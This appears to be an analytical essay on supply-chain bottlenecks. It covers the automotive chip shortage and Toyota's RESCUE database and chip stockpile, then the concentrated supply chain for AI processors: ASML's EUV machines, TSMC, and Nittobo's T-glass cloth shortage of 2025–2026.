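S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023) gives the best estimates of lost production, comparing the stoppages that carmakers announced with their planned production. It estimates that they lost production of more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, another 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. Losses peaked at 3.5 million in the third quarter of 2021. The wait between ordering a chip and its shipment grew from three or four months before the pandemic to a year or more.

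These figures depend on what carmakers would otherwise have built, which nobody can observe. The U.S. Department of Commerce gives a lower figure for 2021, nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected. Some of the lost production may also have hurt carmakers less than it seems, because they put their scarce chips into their most profitable models and charged more for those models. Some carmakers made higher profits on fewer cars.

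Even specialists who followed the shortage closely underestimated it. In August 2021, halfway through the worst quarter, Fulthorpe and Amsrud, analysts at the company that is now S&P Global Mobility, expected the shortage to reduce production by 1.8 to 2.1 million vehicles that quarter. They already knew that the main bottleneck was moving from making wafers to packaging, where workers cut the wafer into chips and put each one in a case that can be soldered to a circuit board. Much of this work takes place in Malaysia and nearby countries, where Covid-19 lockdowns were keeping workers at home.

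### A hidden hub or too little capacity?

Part of the shortage looks like a case of a hidden hub. A carmaker could have bought controllers from both Bosch and Continental, with chips from both NXP and Infineon, and still have depended on the same foundry. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the shortage surprised the industry because it began several tiers below the carmakers. Ashwani Gupta, Nissan's chief operating officer, said of tiers 3 and 4, "We often don't know the risks down there." The Department of Commerce found that chip buyers did not always know where their chips came from.

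In 2021, the foundries were working at full capacity, largely for other customers, so there was no stopped plant that hundreds of companies could help to repair, as there had been at Naka in 2011. S&P Global Mobility says that earlier chip shortages tended to affect one supplier or one type of component, whereas this one affected virtually all suppliers and many types of component.

Most of the shortage came from a general lack of capacity. In the Department of Commerce survey, median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was up to 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. If supply had just met demand in 2019 and had not grown since, about 15% of 2021 orders (17/117) would have gone unfilled, however well buyers knew their supply chains. Supply did grow, so the true gap was probably smaller. A carmaker with a good map of its supply chain might have kept its chip orders in 2020 and avoided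 the back of the queue, but it would largely have been taking chips from other buyers.

Over-ordering can lengthen the queue for scarce chips. Suppose customers need 100 chips and the foundry can make 80. If each customer expects to get only 80% of its order, together they order 125 to get 100. The foundry still makes 80, which is now 64% of the orders, so next time they order 156. The larger orders produce no extra chips, and the foundry can no longer tell how much capacity it needs to build.

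There is less direct evidence of over-ordering than its popularity as an explanation suggests. The Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days* reports that the American survey found no evidence of hoarding. Buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to under five. But low stocks do not rule out over-ordering, because inflated orders add to stock only once they are delivered. Barrett reports that NXP's customers were placing long-term orders they could not cancel, which would have protected NXP if some of the demand was not real.

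The packaging bottleneck of late 2021 was closer to a true hub. Chips from many separate wafer plants were packaged in the same few countries, and a lockdown there could halt car production even when the wafers were ready. Fulthorpe and Amsrud note that packaging earns far lower margins than wafer production, so companies hesitated to build capacity before they were sure of demand. Some packaging machines took 40 weeks to arrive because their makers were also short of chips.

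### What Toyota's database records

After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota asked its tier-1 suppliers to trace where their parts and materials came from. By early 2012 it had mapped the supply chains of about half of its more than 500 direct suppliers in Japan, according to SCDigest's *Toyota Taking Massive Effort to Reduce Its Supply Chain Risk in Japan* (2012). The other half refused to disclose theirs fully for competitive reasons, but promised changes that would let them resume production within two weeks of a disaster. The partial map covered about 1,500 production sites. Toyota judged about 300 of them to be at risk, and these were the only source of almost 1,000 parts.

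Toyota and the computer company Fujitsu developed the map into a database called RESCUE, short for "Reinforce Supply Chain Under Emergency". Toyota told Williams, in *A stronger supply chain since Fukushima*, that the tier-1 supplier for each item collects the name of every company in the chain and the name and address of its production site. These records form a tree for each item. The tree for a headlight includes the makers of the lens, the materials used to treat its surface, and the lubricant on the rubber pieces.

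After a fire, Toyota's staff search the database by company and site. After an earthquake, they search by city or prefecture to list the suppliers that might be damaged and the items each one makes. They then check the suppliers one by one, starting where the shaking was strongest. Toyota also identifies items made at only one site, according to a 2015 collection of case studies on disaster preparation from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat. Suppliers are supposed to update their entries whenever they introduce a new item or the person responsible changes.

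Suppliers had reason to fear that Toyota would use their data to push down prices. Toyota agreed in advance to use the data only to prepare for and respond to disasters, and let suppliers limit what they disclosed. *Suppliers, Not Subcontractors* (2024), published on the company's own news site, Toyota Times, explains that Toyota can discuss transactions directly only with tier-1 firms, because intervening in what they pay tier 2 could legally count as an abuse of its bargaining power.

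The published numbers don't show exactly how large RESCUE is. Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Tracking 13,000 Suppliers in Japan*, citing the newspaper Nikkei, says that it reaches the tenth tier of suppliers. Toyota's *Five Years On* (2016) counts items, while Science & Technology Office Tokyo's *Toyota looks to develop ways to disaster-proof its supply chains* counts suppliers and gives a far larger number.

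| Year | What the figure counts | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Essential components that Toyota monitors closely | 4,000 | Gardner Business Media |
| 2015 | Suppliers in Japan | 13,000 | Gardner Business Media |
| 2015 | Manufacturing facilities | 30,000 | Gardner Business Media |
| 2016 | Items | 6,800 | Toyota |
| 2019 | "Parts suppliers" | 400,000 | Science & Technology Office Tokyo |
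| 2024 | Companies in Toyota's whole Japanese supply chain | 60,000 | Toyota Times |

Toyota's whole Japanese supply chain has only about 60,000 companies, so the 400,000 "parts suppliers" are probably entries in the trees, with the same company appearing under many items. That is an average of about 59 entries for each of the 6,800 items, which seems plausible for something like a headlight.

Toyota's chart of its parts suppliers shows about 400 companies in tier 1, 10,000 in tier 2, 20,000 in tier 3 and 28,000 beyond that, or roughly 60,000 in all, but it may count a company more than once from tier 2 onwards. If 200 tier-2 firms buy from one resin maker and the chart counts it each time, the resin maker adds 200 to the total. A diamond-shaped supply chain, which narrows again in its lower tiers, would then look like a pyramid.

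### From two weeks to half a day

Toyota says it now takes half a day to learn how a disaster has affected its suppliers, down from about two weeks in 2011. FOURIN's *Toyota Motor's New Procurement Strategy* (2020) also gives half a day, and Barrett gives 12 hours. Science & Technology Office Tokyo says the 2011 search took three weeks.

All these figures seem to come from Toyota, and they compare very different disasters. When an earthquake hit Niigata prefecture in June 2019, Toyota confirmed within half a day that its parts supply was undamaged. Checking suppliers that are all still operating and reachable by telephone is much easier than the search Toyota faced in 2011. RESCUE very probably saved a lot of time, but the search after a disaster like the one in 2011 would take longer than 12 hours.

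The time saved is also short compared with many stoppages. A carmaker that had learned about Naka 13 days earlier in 2011 would still have waited until August for the restarted lines to ship chips. The extra days help mainly if the carmaker can use them, for example to buy remaining stock or move production to a site it has already approved.

When an earthquake struck off Fukushima in February 2021, Toyota's staff used the address search to find the affected suppliers within hours. Toyota nevertheless announced in *Adjustments to Domestic Production due to Earthquake in February 2021* (2021) that 12 of its 28 Japanese lines, at eight plants, would stop for lack of parts. Toyota told Williams that the damage to its operations was far smaller than in 2011, but that some suppliers had not finished preparing backups.

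### Two to six months of chips

Toyota preferred to protect itself with a second supplier or a second site, and by 2019 it had arranged alternatives for most parts. It could not do so for chips and some other items that need complex processing. Toyota had begun planning for such parts within months of the 2011 earthquake. Just Auto reported that Toyota would ask suppliers further down the chain to hold perhaps a few months' stock of specialised parts that only one site could make.

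According to Reuters, Toyota required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips for it, depending on the time between order and delivery. Parts makers such as Denso, chipmakers such as Renesas and TSMC, and chip traders kept the stock. Toyota paid for the chips by returning part of the savings from the price cuts it demands from its suppliers every year.

S&P Global Mobility says that the average car contained about $500 worth of chips in 2020. Toyota planned to build 9.3 million vehicles in the year to March 2022, so four months' stock of all their chips would be worth about $1.6 billion. At the 10% yearly holding cost used in the earlier examples, keeping that stock would cost about $155 million a year. If Toyota earned $2,000 on each car, the stock would have to prevent the loss of an average of 78,000 cars a year to cover its cost, or about 780,000 over ten years. This probably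 overstates the cost, because cars had fewer chips earlier in the decade, the rule may not have covered every chip, and Japanese interest rates were close to zero. The cost was still substantial, which helps explain why other carmakers had not built up similar stocks.

How long a stock lasts depends on how many chips keep arriving. If deliveries fall to a fraction *d* of what the assembly lines use, a stock of *S* months lasts

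$$
t = \frac{S}{1-d} \text{ months}
$$

A four-month stock of chips lasts four months if deliveries stop completely, eight if half the chips still arrive, and 16 if three quarters do. Once it runs out, output falls to the level of deliveries. The rule suited a disaster like the one in 2011, when a plant stopped for a few months and then recovered. In a two-year shortage, stock could only postpone the losses unless deliveries stayed close to normal.

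### Toyota's lead and how it ended

In February 2021, Toyota said it expected no significant disruption from the chip shortage and raised its profit forecast for the year by 54%. By then Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford, Honda and Stellantis had all slowed or stopped some production. Honda and Nissan together expected to sell 250,000 fewer cars through March, largely because of the chip shortage. Toyota warned its suppliers that plants in the Czech Republic, Turkey and Britain might have to stop, but a month later only the Czech plant had stopped.

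The gap widened in the spring. GM had cut 278,000 vehicles from production by the end of May, and Ford had to halve its worldwide production in the second quarter. Toyota expected chip-related closures to reduce its output in Japan by 20,000 vehicles, less than 1% of its production there for the year. That quarter, Toyota sold more vehicles in North America than GM, the first time since 1998 that GM had not led the market.

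Ford was among the carmakers hit worst by the shortage, although years earlier it had helped develop a method for finding the suppliers whose failure would do the most damage. It is unclear whether Ford was using the method on its chips by 2020. Even if it was, a model that simulated closing one chip supplier at a time would have missed a shortage that affected them all.

Toyota's lead shrank sharply in August. It announced it would suspend production for various periods at all 14 of its Japanese assembly plants and cut its September production plan by 40% (SupplyChainBrain, *Toyota Cuts Shows Covid Ravaging Even Best Supply Planners*, 2021). Its head of purchasing blamed infections and lockdowns at suppliers in South-East Asia, and its North American sales chief said the problems went far beyond chips.

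The stock formula fits these events rather well. Harman, a maker of car audio systems, began to run short of chips in November 2020, ten months before Toyota's big cut. Under the formula, four months' stock lasts ten months if 60% of the usual chips arrive, after which output drops by 40%. The match is probably partly luck, since lockdowns had worsened the shortage over the summer and other parts were missing too.

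Over the full two years, Toyota still did much better than the other three. The table gives the companies' own figures for worldwide sales, in millions of vehicles. Toyota's figures include its subsidiaries Daihatsu and Hino, and Ford's are sales to dealers.

| Company | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 10.7 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Volkswagen | 11.0 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
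| General Motors | 7.7 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Ford | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

By 2022, Toyota's sales had almost returned to their 2019 level, while the others' were still more than a fifth below theirs. The chip shortage cannot explain the whole difference, because GM and Ford had withdrawn from some markets, and Volkswagen and GM were losing market share to local brands in China. Sales also exceed production when dealers run down their stocks.

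Toyota had not solved its own problem either. In August 2022 it was still suspending production in Japan because of the chip shortage. At the end of April 2023, more than 800,000 customer orders in Japan were awaiting delivery, according to The Star's *High level of Toyota supply-chain resilience*, an opinion column first published by Bloomberg.

### Map, stock or bargaining power?

A supplier map was evidently not enough to keep a carmaker's lines running, which suggests that Toyota's map was not the main reason for its lead. After 2011, Nissan also built a database that covered its lower tiers, could be searched by area after an earthquake, and listed priority suppliers whose parts were hard to replace. Nissan told Williams that its policy was to hold enough stock to last until it could replace a disrupted source, but it still had to stop lines in early 2021 for lack of chips. Its database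 may have been less complete than Toyota's, as Gupta's remark about tiers 3 and 4 suggests.

SupplyChainBrain names Toyota and BMW as the two manufacturers least affected by the chip shortage in the first half of 2021, although BMW apparently had no equivalent of RESCUE. BMW was only then helping to set up Catena-X, a shared supplier database for the European car industry. Oliver Ganser, the BMW manager who chaired the project, said the industry's existing structures provided too little oversight of the supply chain. BMW had said early in the year that it had ordered enough chips and expected its suppliers to deliver, but it, too, expected to restrict production in the second half.

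These comparisons suggest that having chips, or firm orders for them, mattered more in early 2021 than knowing the lower-tier suppliers. That makes sense because Toyota designed RESCUE to show which suppliers are near an earthquake or a fire, and a worldwide shortage has no single location.

The map may still have helped Toyota decide what to stock. A Toyota spokeswoman told Bloomberg Businessweek that communication with lower-tier suppliers had alerted the company early to the need to stockpile chips, and RESCUE identifies parts that only one site makes. But Toyota had already lost months of production partly because of Naka, so it did not need a ten-tier map to know that chips were a risk. The map was probably more useful for obscure items such as resins and coatings, which were not the main problem in early 2021.

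Toyota's supplier database also seems to have helped in the first months of the pandemic. When the virus spread in China in January 2020, Toyota checked its stocks and planned alternative production quickly enough to protect its Japanese plants. FOURIN reports that between February and June, a lack of parts stopped Toyota's production only at some factories in South-East Asia. Mazda says its own risk system helped it detect delays and shortages during lockdowns, but neither company can show what would have happened without its system.

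Toyota's bargaining power made both the supplier map and the chip stock possible. Harman, which buys chips but does not make them, had to put Toyota first in a shortage and secure enough chips to supply it for at least four months. Suppliers could refuse a smaller carmaker the same terms. Putting Toyota first may have left fewer chips for Harman's other customers. Toyota's power had limits, however. Half of its direct suppliers had refused full disclosure in 2012, and it had to pay for the stock by giving up some of the price cuts it received from suppliers.

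Toyota differed from its rivals in other ways that could account for part of its lead. It had made its own microcontrollers for three decades, and all four of Reuters' sources considered the knowledge it gained a major reason for its success, though two of them were Toyota engineers and may have been inclined to think so. Toyota had also become less lean in general. The Star reports that its inventories, measured in days, grew by 50% over a decade, and that the increase was in factory materials, not unsold cars. Its strong ties with Denso and its mix of models and markets may also have helped.

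Toyota is a single case and differed from other carmakers in many ways, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each factor helped. The most likely explanation is that stock helped most in early 2021, that Toyota got the stock because suppliers could not easily refuse, and that the map helped less, by showing where stock was needed. Toyota's experience is better evidence for the value of acting on a known risk than for the value of finding unknown hubs.

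Rivals can copy much of this. Fujitsu sells a general version of the database, and Toyota's *Sustainability Data Book* says the company shares the system with other firms through the Japanese carmakers' association. In 2021 Ford and GM talked about dealing directly with chipmakers, but some carmakers again had too little stock when another chip shortage hit in 2025. The stockpile is hardest to copy during a shortage, when the need for it is most obvious. If every carmaker tried to build up four months of chips within one year, the industry's demand would rise by a third for that year. Toyota had bought its reserve when chipmakers had spare capacity.

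## Lithography machines, leading-edge chips and glass cloth

The chips that carmakers lacked in 2021 were mostly old designs. The processors that train and run AI models need the newest production methods, and their supply chain is much narrower. The American company Nvidia designs many of these processors, and the foundry TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC prints their finest layers with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each processor then goes onto a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the computer. The core of a large substrate contains glass cloth, and the Japanese company Nittobo makes about 90% of the best kind.

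Governments and investors have watched ASML and TSMC for years, whereas Nittobo drew wide attention only after its glass cloth ran short at the end of 2024. Since all three contribute to the same product, comparing them shows how much it matters whether people know about a hub.

### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The narrowest line they can print in a dense pattern is roughly

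$$
\text{line width} = k \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}
$$

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, *NA* (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect, and *k* depends on the process. With *k* at 0.3, a demanding but realistic value, the three main types of machine compare as follows.

| Type of machine | Wavelength (nanometres) | *NA* | Line width (nanometres) |
|---|---|---|---|
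| Deep ultraviolet, with water between lens and wafer | 193 | 1.35 | 43 |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 | 0.33 | 12 |
| High NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 7 |

Chipmakers can print finer patterns on the older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error. (The lengths in names such as "3-nanometre process" no longer match any width on the chip.)

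EUV light is hard to produce and steer. Inside the machine, a laser from the German company Trumpf hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns each into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light at best, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors (0.7 to the power of 10). The machine therefore needs a very powerful laser and nearly perfect mirrors.

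Nikon and Canon, ASML's Japanese rivals, gave up on EUV while it was still unclear whether the method would work in a factory. ASML kept developing it for about two decades, partly with its customers' money. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together committed €1.38 billion to ASML's research and bought 23% of its shares.

The market leaves little room for a second developer. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard EUV machines and planned to increase it by 30% for 2027, to about 85. A standard machine costs €170 to €200 million and a High NA machine about €350 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. The standard machines would bring in €11 to €13 billion in 2026, and a newcomer would need many years and billions of euros to compete for a share of that. Chinese companies have a stronger reason to try, because the Dutch government does not let ASML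 sell them EUV machines. heise online describes their progress with their own lithography machines as gradual.

### ASML's own suppliers

ASML's *2025 Annual Report* counts 5,100 suppliers, but the mirrors and other optics come from one, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT. longform.social quotes the report's warning that if Zeiss could not maintain or expand its capacity, "ASML would be materially unable to conduct its business." ASML agreed in 2016 to pay €1 billion for 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT, and a decade later it still has no second source. It can raise its output only gradually, which heise online attributes largely to its dependence on Zeiss and Trumpf. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Quartr, a service that summarises investor calls, demand exceeded the capacity ASML had planned for 2027 and 2028.

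A fire at Zeiss or ASML would still do less immediate harm than the loss of the Naka plant did. If ASML shipped nothing for six months, chipmakers would go without about 32 new machines, which would mainly slow growth. The hundreds they already own would keep printing as long as spare parts lasted.

Chipmakers can also have trouble with suppliers of much simpler products. During the previous chip shortage, some machines that TSMC had ordered took up to 18 months to arrive. Nikkei Asia reported that Screen, a Japanese maker of cleaning machines for chip plants, could not get enough valves, tubes, pumps and special plastic containers.

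### Why the newest chips come from TSMC

By common estimates, TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Much of the reason is the price of a plant. In 2024 TSMC expected to spend more than $65 billion on three plants in Arizona, or over $20 billion each. If a foundry has to recover $20 billion in five years from a plant that can process 30,000 wafers a month, that cost comes to about $11,000 per wafer when the plant is full and $22,000 when it is half empty. A foundry with fewer customers must therefore charge more or accept losses.

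Volume also teaches engineers how to make fewer faulty chips. In the simplest model, the share of working chips is

$$
\text{yield} = e^{-AD}
$$

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. The main processor in Nvidia's Hopper generation covers about 8.1 square centimetres. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, only 20% of such chips would work. With 0.1, 44% would, so halving the defects more than doubles the output of the same plant. Real yields are higher because designers include spare circuits, but the advantage of having few defects remains. Engineers find the causes of defects by running wafers and studying the failures. The foundry with the most orders gets the most practice, and its better yield attracts more orders.

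Customers also have to show a foundry their designs years before launch. TSMC sells no chips of its own, while Samsung and Intel compete with some of the companies whose orders they want. Once engineers have fitted a design to TSMC's process, they would have to redo much of the layout and testing to move it to another foundry, just as Denso would have had to rewrite its programs to use another company's microcontroller.

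TSMC has been building plants outside Taiwan. It began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024, and in March 2025 it raised its planned investment there to $165 billion. It also has a plant for older processes in Kumamoto, Japan, and has started building another in Dresden, Germany. These sites protect customers against an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan, but not against problems that affect the whole company. The protection is also incomplete if later production steps still take place in Taiwan. In 2025, AI processors made in Arizona still had to go there for advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory.

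ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel was using High NA machines in volume production of some of its Core Ultra processors. Intel now has approved processes for printing certain layers on either a High NA or a standard EUV machine, with equal yields, but both machines come from ASML. The processors are Intel's own, so they don't show that TSMC's customers are ready to move to Intel.

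Some customers are looking elsewhere because TSMC has no spare capacity. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that Nvidia and others still faced shortages in July and that work was moving to other foundries and packaging companies. These customers may return when TSMC's queue shortens.

### A cloth that keeps the chip flat

Silicon expands much less than most circuit-board materials when it gets hot. If the board under a large processor expands more than the processor, the package bends and connections can crack. T-glass, Nittobo's low-expansion glass, reduces this mismatch. Ordinary glass cloth, called E-glass, is good enough for small or cool chips.

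TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026) reports that T-glass expands by 2.8 parts per million per degree. Silicon expands by about 2.6 and E-glass by about 5.4. A 100-millimetre-wide piece of silicon warmed by 80 °C therefore grows by 0.021 millimetres, compared with 0.022 for T-glass and 0.043 for E-glass. The whole board grows more than its glass because it also contains resin and copper. This is probably why Nittobo is working on a version for 2028 that expands by 2.0 parts per million per degree, less than silicon.

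Nittobo melts the glass in electric furnaces at 1,600 to 1,700 °C, draws it into fibres much thinner than a hair, twists them into yarn and weaves the yarn into cloth. It sells the cloth to laminate makers such as Resonac and Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, the company whose hydrogen peroxide ran short in 2011. The laminate makers soak the cloth in resin and press it together with copper foil. Substrate makers such as Ibiden build wiring on the laminate, and a packaging company mounts the processor on the finished substrate. If TSMC does the packaging and buys the substrate, Nittobo is a tier-4 supplier to Nvidia.

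Demand for the cloth grows with the size of the package as well as the number of packages. Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* gives the size of the interposer, a layer under the processor, as 814 square millimetres for Nvidia's Hopper and 1,700 for the next generation, Blackwell, although these numbers match the area of the processors themselves. TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) reports another significant increase in the substrate's area and number of layers for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

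### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Wang and Wang's *T-Glass shortage chokes CoWoS substrate supply, Nittobo delays ramp-up* dates the shortage from the end of 2024. By June 2025, senior executives from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft were visiting Nittobo frequently, according to Chiang and Hsiao's *Race for T-Glass heats up as AI giants lock in supply*. Apple, which had used the cloth in iPhone chips before the AI boom, sent staff to Japan that autumn. It also asked Japanese officials to help it get a larger share, according to Tom's Hardware's *Glass cloth could be the next great AI shortage*.

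The visits produced no more cloth. "No additional capacity is no additional capacity, even if you pressure Nittobo," a source told Nikkei Asia, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly faces critical chip component shortage*. The visits may still have influenced who got the cloth. According to a circuit-board executive cited in TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026. As with nylon-12 in 2012, any supply that one group of buyers secured was unavailable to the others. heise online's *Chip carrier shortage* predicts that makers of PC parts will run short first because they earn less per chip than the AI companies do.

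Prices rose by 20 to 30%, and the wait for laminates grew from 8–10 weeks to more than 20. Wang reports in *Glass fiber shortage hits IC substrates* that Resonac raised its laminate prices, followed by Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, which raised its prices by 30%. But heise online calculates that a 25% rise adds only cents or a few euros to the cost of a processor or graphics card. Higher prices did little to reduce demand, because a company that earns thousands of dollars on an AI processor won't use less cloth to save a few euros.

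Nittobo profited from the shortage. From April to June 2026, sales in its electronic materials business rose by 30% and operating profit by 70%, to ¥7.0 billion, according to Nittobo's *Consolidated Financial Results for the First Three Months* (2026). In August it said it planned no further T-glass price increases unless energy costs stayed high. Analysts cited in November by the Chinese financial site 中财网, in *日东纺AI电子布量利双升* (2026), still expected it to charge more as new capacity came into use.

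The shortage has also reached ordinary electronics. Evertiq's *PCB, copper & laminate supply update* (2026) reports that glass cloth was still the bottleneck in late November and that prices were rising every month. Laminate makers had moved capacity to advanced materials for AI products, so even FR-4, the standard circuit-board material, was becoming harder to get.

### Who had noticed Nittobo?

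Nittobo's direct customers knew about the glass cloth shortage early. 小島 (2026) reports in *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, that laminate makers have explained to investors every quarter since about 2024 that they could not get enough glass cloth. Anyone who followed those briefings could have learned of the shortage without a supply map.

Hiroki Kajikawa, a senior executive at Nittobo, told the magazine that the company sold only to laminate makers and had not previously had the chance to talk directly with companies such as Nvidia. Bilal Hachemi, an analyst at Yole Group who follows substrate suppliers, told Tom's Hardware that he had never before seen Nvidia approach a materials supplier that far upstream.

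Some people at Nvidia may still have known of Nittobo. Apple almost certainly did, because it had adopted the cloth early and Mitsubishi Gas Chemical makes its substrate materials. As with Naka, the most likely explanation is that people in several companies knew about the supplier, but few saw how much would depend on it once AI processors became large and numerous.

### When will there be enough?

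Nittobo announced a ¥15 billion expansion in Fukushima prefecture in September 2025. Wang and Strom's *Nittobo to triple T-Glass cloth capacity by 2027* gives the date that many reports repeated, but the company now plans to reach three times its starting capacity only in the year to March 2029. The new plant's first cloth is due to ship in July 2027, according to Sean's *What Does Nittobo Do?* (2026), an investor's analysis of company filings.

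Sean identifies the furnaces for special glass yarn as the slowest step. Nittobo is doubling its yarn capacity in Taiwan and plans to have Nan Ya Plastics, a competitor, weave about 20% of its cloth by 2027. Outsourcing the weaving gets more use out of the yarn but does not create a second source of yarn, so a laminate maker that bought cloth from both companies could still depend entirely on Nittobo's furnaces.

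The expected end of the shortage has moved later. In January 2026, Nikkei Asia expected it to last until at least the second half of 2027. In June, *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) reported that it would last through all of 2027. In August, Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said of the tripling of capacity that "even this expansion will not be enough". In November the company added another ¥20 billion, which should bring capacity to 3.6 times the starting level a year later, according to *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026).

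Whether that is enough depends on how fast demand grows. The table sets both demand and capacity at 1 in the year to March 2026.

| | Year to March 2029 | Year to March 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Demand growing 30% a year | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Demand growing 40% a year | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Demand growing 50% a year | 3.4 | 5.1 |

Demand already exceeded capacity at the start, so supply is tighter than the table implies. At 50% growth, the shortage would continue throughout. At 30%, about a fifth of Nittobo's capacity would stand idle by 2030, even before counting cloth from competitors. Nittobo's caution is easier to understand given that a difference of 20 percentage points in forecast growth separates a severe shortage from an expensive surplus.

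Competitors have found T-glass hard to copy. The fibres must be perfectly round and free of bubbles, and a fault in a few cents' worth of glass can ruin a processor that sells for thousands of dollars. Taiwan Glass, China's Grace Fabric and others have struggled with low yields. Apple sent employees to Grace Fabric and asked Mitsubishi Gas Chemical to supervise Grace Fabric's quality improvements. Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, tried Unitika, a Japanese maker of very thin low-expansion cloth, but Unitika produces far less than Nittobo.

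More suppliers are entering the market. DIGITIMES's *News tagged Nittobo* lists Asahi Kasei's entry into cloth for AI chip substrates in April 2026. In August, DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求* (2026) described a second group of suppliers taking shape in Taiwan, but warned that their capacity would count only after they improved their yields and passed customers' tests. Several companies are also developing quartz cloth, and one from a Chinese maker has passed Nvidia's certification. Quartz cloth may ease supply for boards that carry fast signals sooner than for the cores of chip packages.

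### The earlier shortage in the same package

The substrate also contains an insulating film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company that developed it from its work on seasonings. Substrate makers stack this Ajinomoto build-up film (ABF) between layers of copper wiring. Ajinomoto's share of the market for such films is reportedly even higher than Nittobo's share of T-glass. According to heise online, both near-monopolies exist because the materials are hard to make and for a long time earned too little profit to be worth copying.

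In 2021 ABF substrates ran short. Wu and Mochizuki (2021), in *Shares of this obscure chip component supplier have surged by over 1200%*, report that Intel, Nvidia and AMD all warned of shortages, and that Broadcom's customers had to wait 70 weeks for its main router chips. A substrate cost from 50 cents to a little over $20. The bottleneck was mainly the substrate makers' capacity rather than Ajinomoto's film. The substrate makers had lost money in earlier slumps, so they had been slow to add capacity.

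Analysts at Citigroup expected supply to grow by 16% a year through 2024 and demand by 18 to 19%. At those rates, if supply and demand had started out equal, demand would have been 5 to 8% above supply after three years. Every advanced processor needs a substrate, so a gap of that size would leave 5 to 7% of orders unfilled.

AMD responded by paying for substrate capacity reserved for its own use. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said the industry had under-invested. Four years later, AMD's executives were among the visitors to Nittobo. The reserved substrate lines could not run without glass cloth, which came from further upstream. AMD may well have benefited from its investment in the meantime, but to be protected in 2025 it would have had to ask which materials the new lines would need and who made them.

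### What earlier knowledge could have bought

New glass cloth capacity is cheap by industry standards. Nittobo's expansion cost ¥15 billion (about $100 million), less than one standard EUV machine. If a chip company earns $20,000 on each AI processor, a plant of that size would pay for itself by preventing the loss of 5,000 processors.

Timing would have been harder. The first shipments are due in July 2027, 22 months after the September 2025 announcement. With the same lead time, a buyer who wanted new cloth when the shortage began at the end of 2024 would have had to commit money by about February 2023, weeks after ChatGPT had made AI a popular product. A buyer who acted in the autumn of 2023, when the boom was obvious, could have had the cloth by the summer of 2025, almost two years earlier than it will now arrive. Knowing about Nittobo was therefore useful only with a good forecast of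 demand.

Nittobo had earlier expanded its production of special glass for 5G networks, but demand fell short of its hopes until demand from AI filled the new production lines. That experience gave it reason to wait for certain orders before expanding again. A buyer that wanted it to build sooner could have committed to buying a fixed quantity for several years, so that the buyer would bear the loss if demand was low.

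Prepayment would probably have mattered less than the guarantee, because Nittobo held ¥45 billion in cash at the end of June 2026 and is paying for its expansion with its own money. A customer can offer both prepayment and a guarantee to a supplier without such reserves. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay the American glassmaker Corning up to $6 billion through 2030 for fibre-optic cable and is helping to fund a larger plant. The plant will also serve Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others, so Meta is helping to fund capacity that its competitors will use. Chipmakers have made similar arrangements with their own customers, and ASML (2026) says that long-term agreements are supporting the chipmakers' expansion.

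Stockpiling cloth might have been simpler. Nittobo expects its electronic materials business to sell ¥77.8 billion in the year to March 2027, so six months' worth of everything it makes for electronics would cost about $250 million. If a buyer had still received 80% of the cloth it needed, a six-month stock would have covered the rest for 30 months, from the end of 2024 to the middle of 2027. Growing demand would have used it up sooner. As with Toyota's chips, the buyer would have had to build the stock before the shortage.

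Funding a second maker would have taken the longest. Nittobo has decades of experience with its glass recipe and melting method, and money alone could not have given Grace Fabric the same yields in two years. But customers' tests also take time, and a maker that had started them in 2022 would have been much further along by 2025.

None of these measures would have guaranteed more AI processors. A package needs a processor and memory as well as a substrate, and TSMC's production lines were also full. If TSMC could not have made more processors, extra cloth would only have piled up at the laminate makers. It is unclear how many AI processors the cloth shortage prevented, and the measures might have helped makers of phones, PCs and ordinary circuit boards more.

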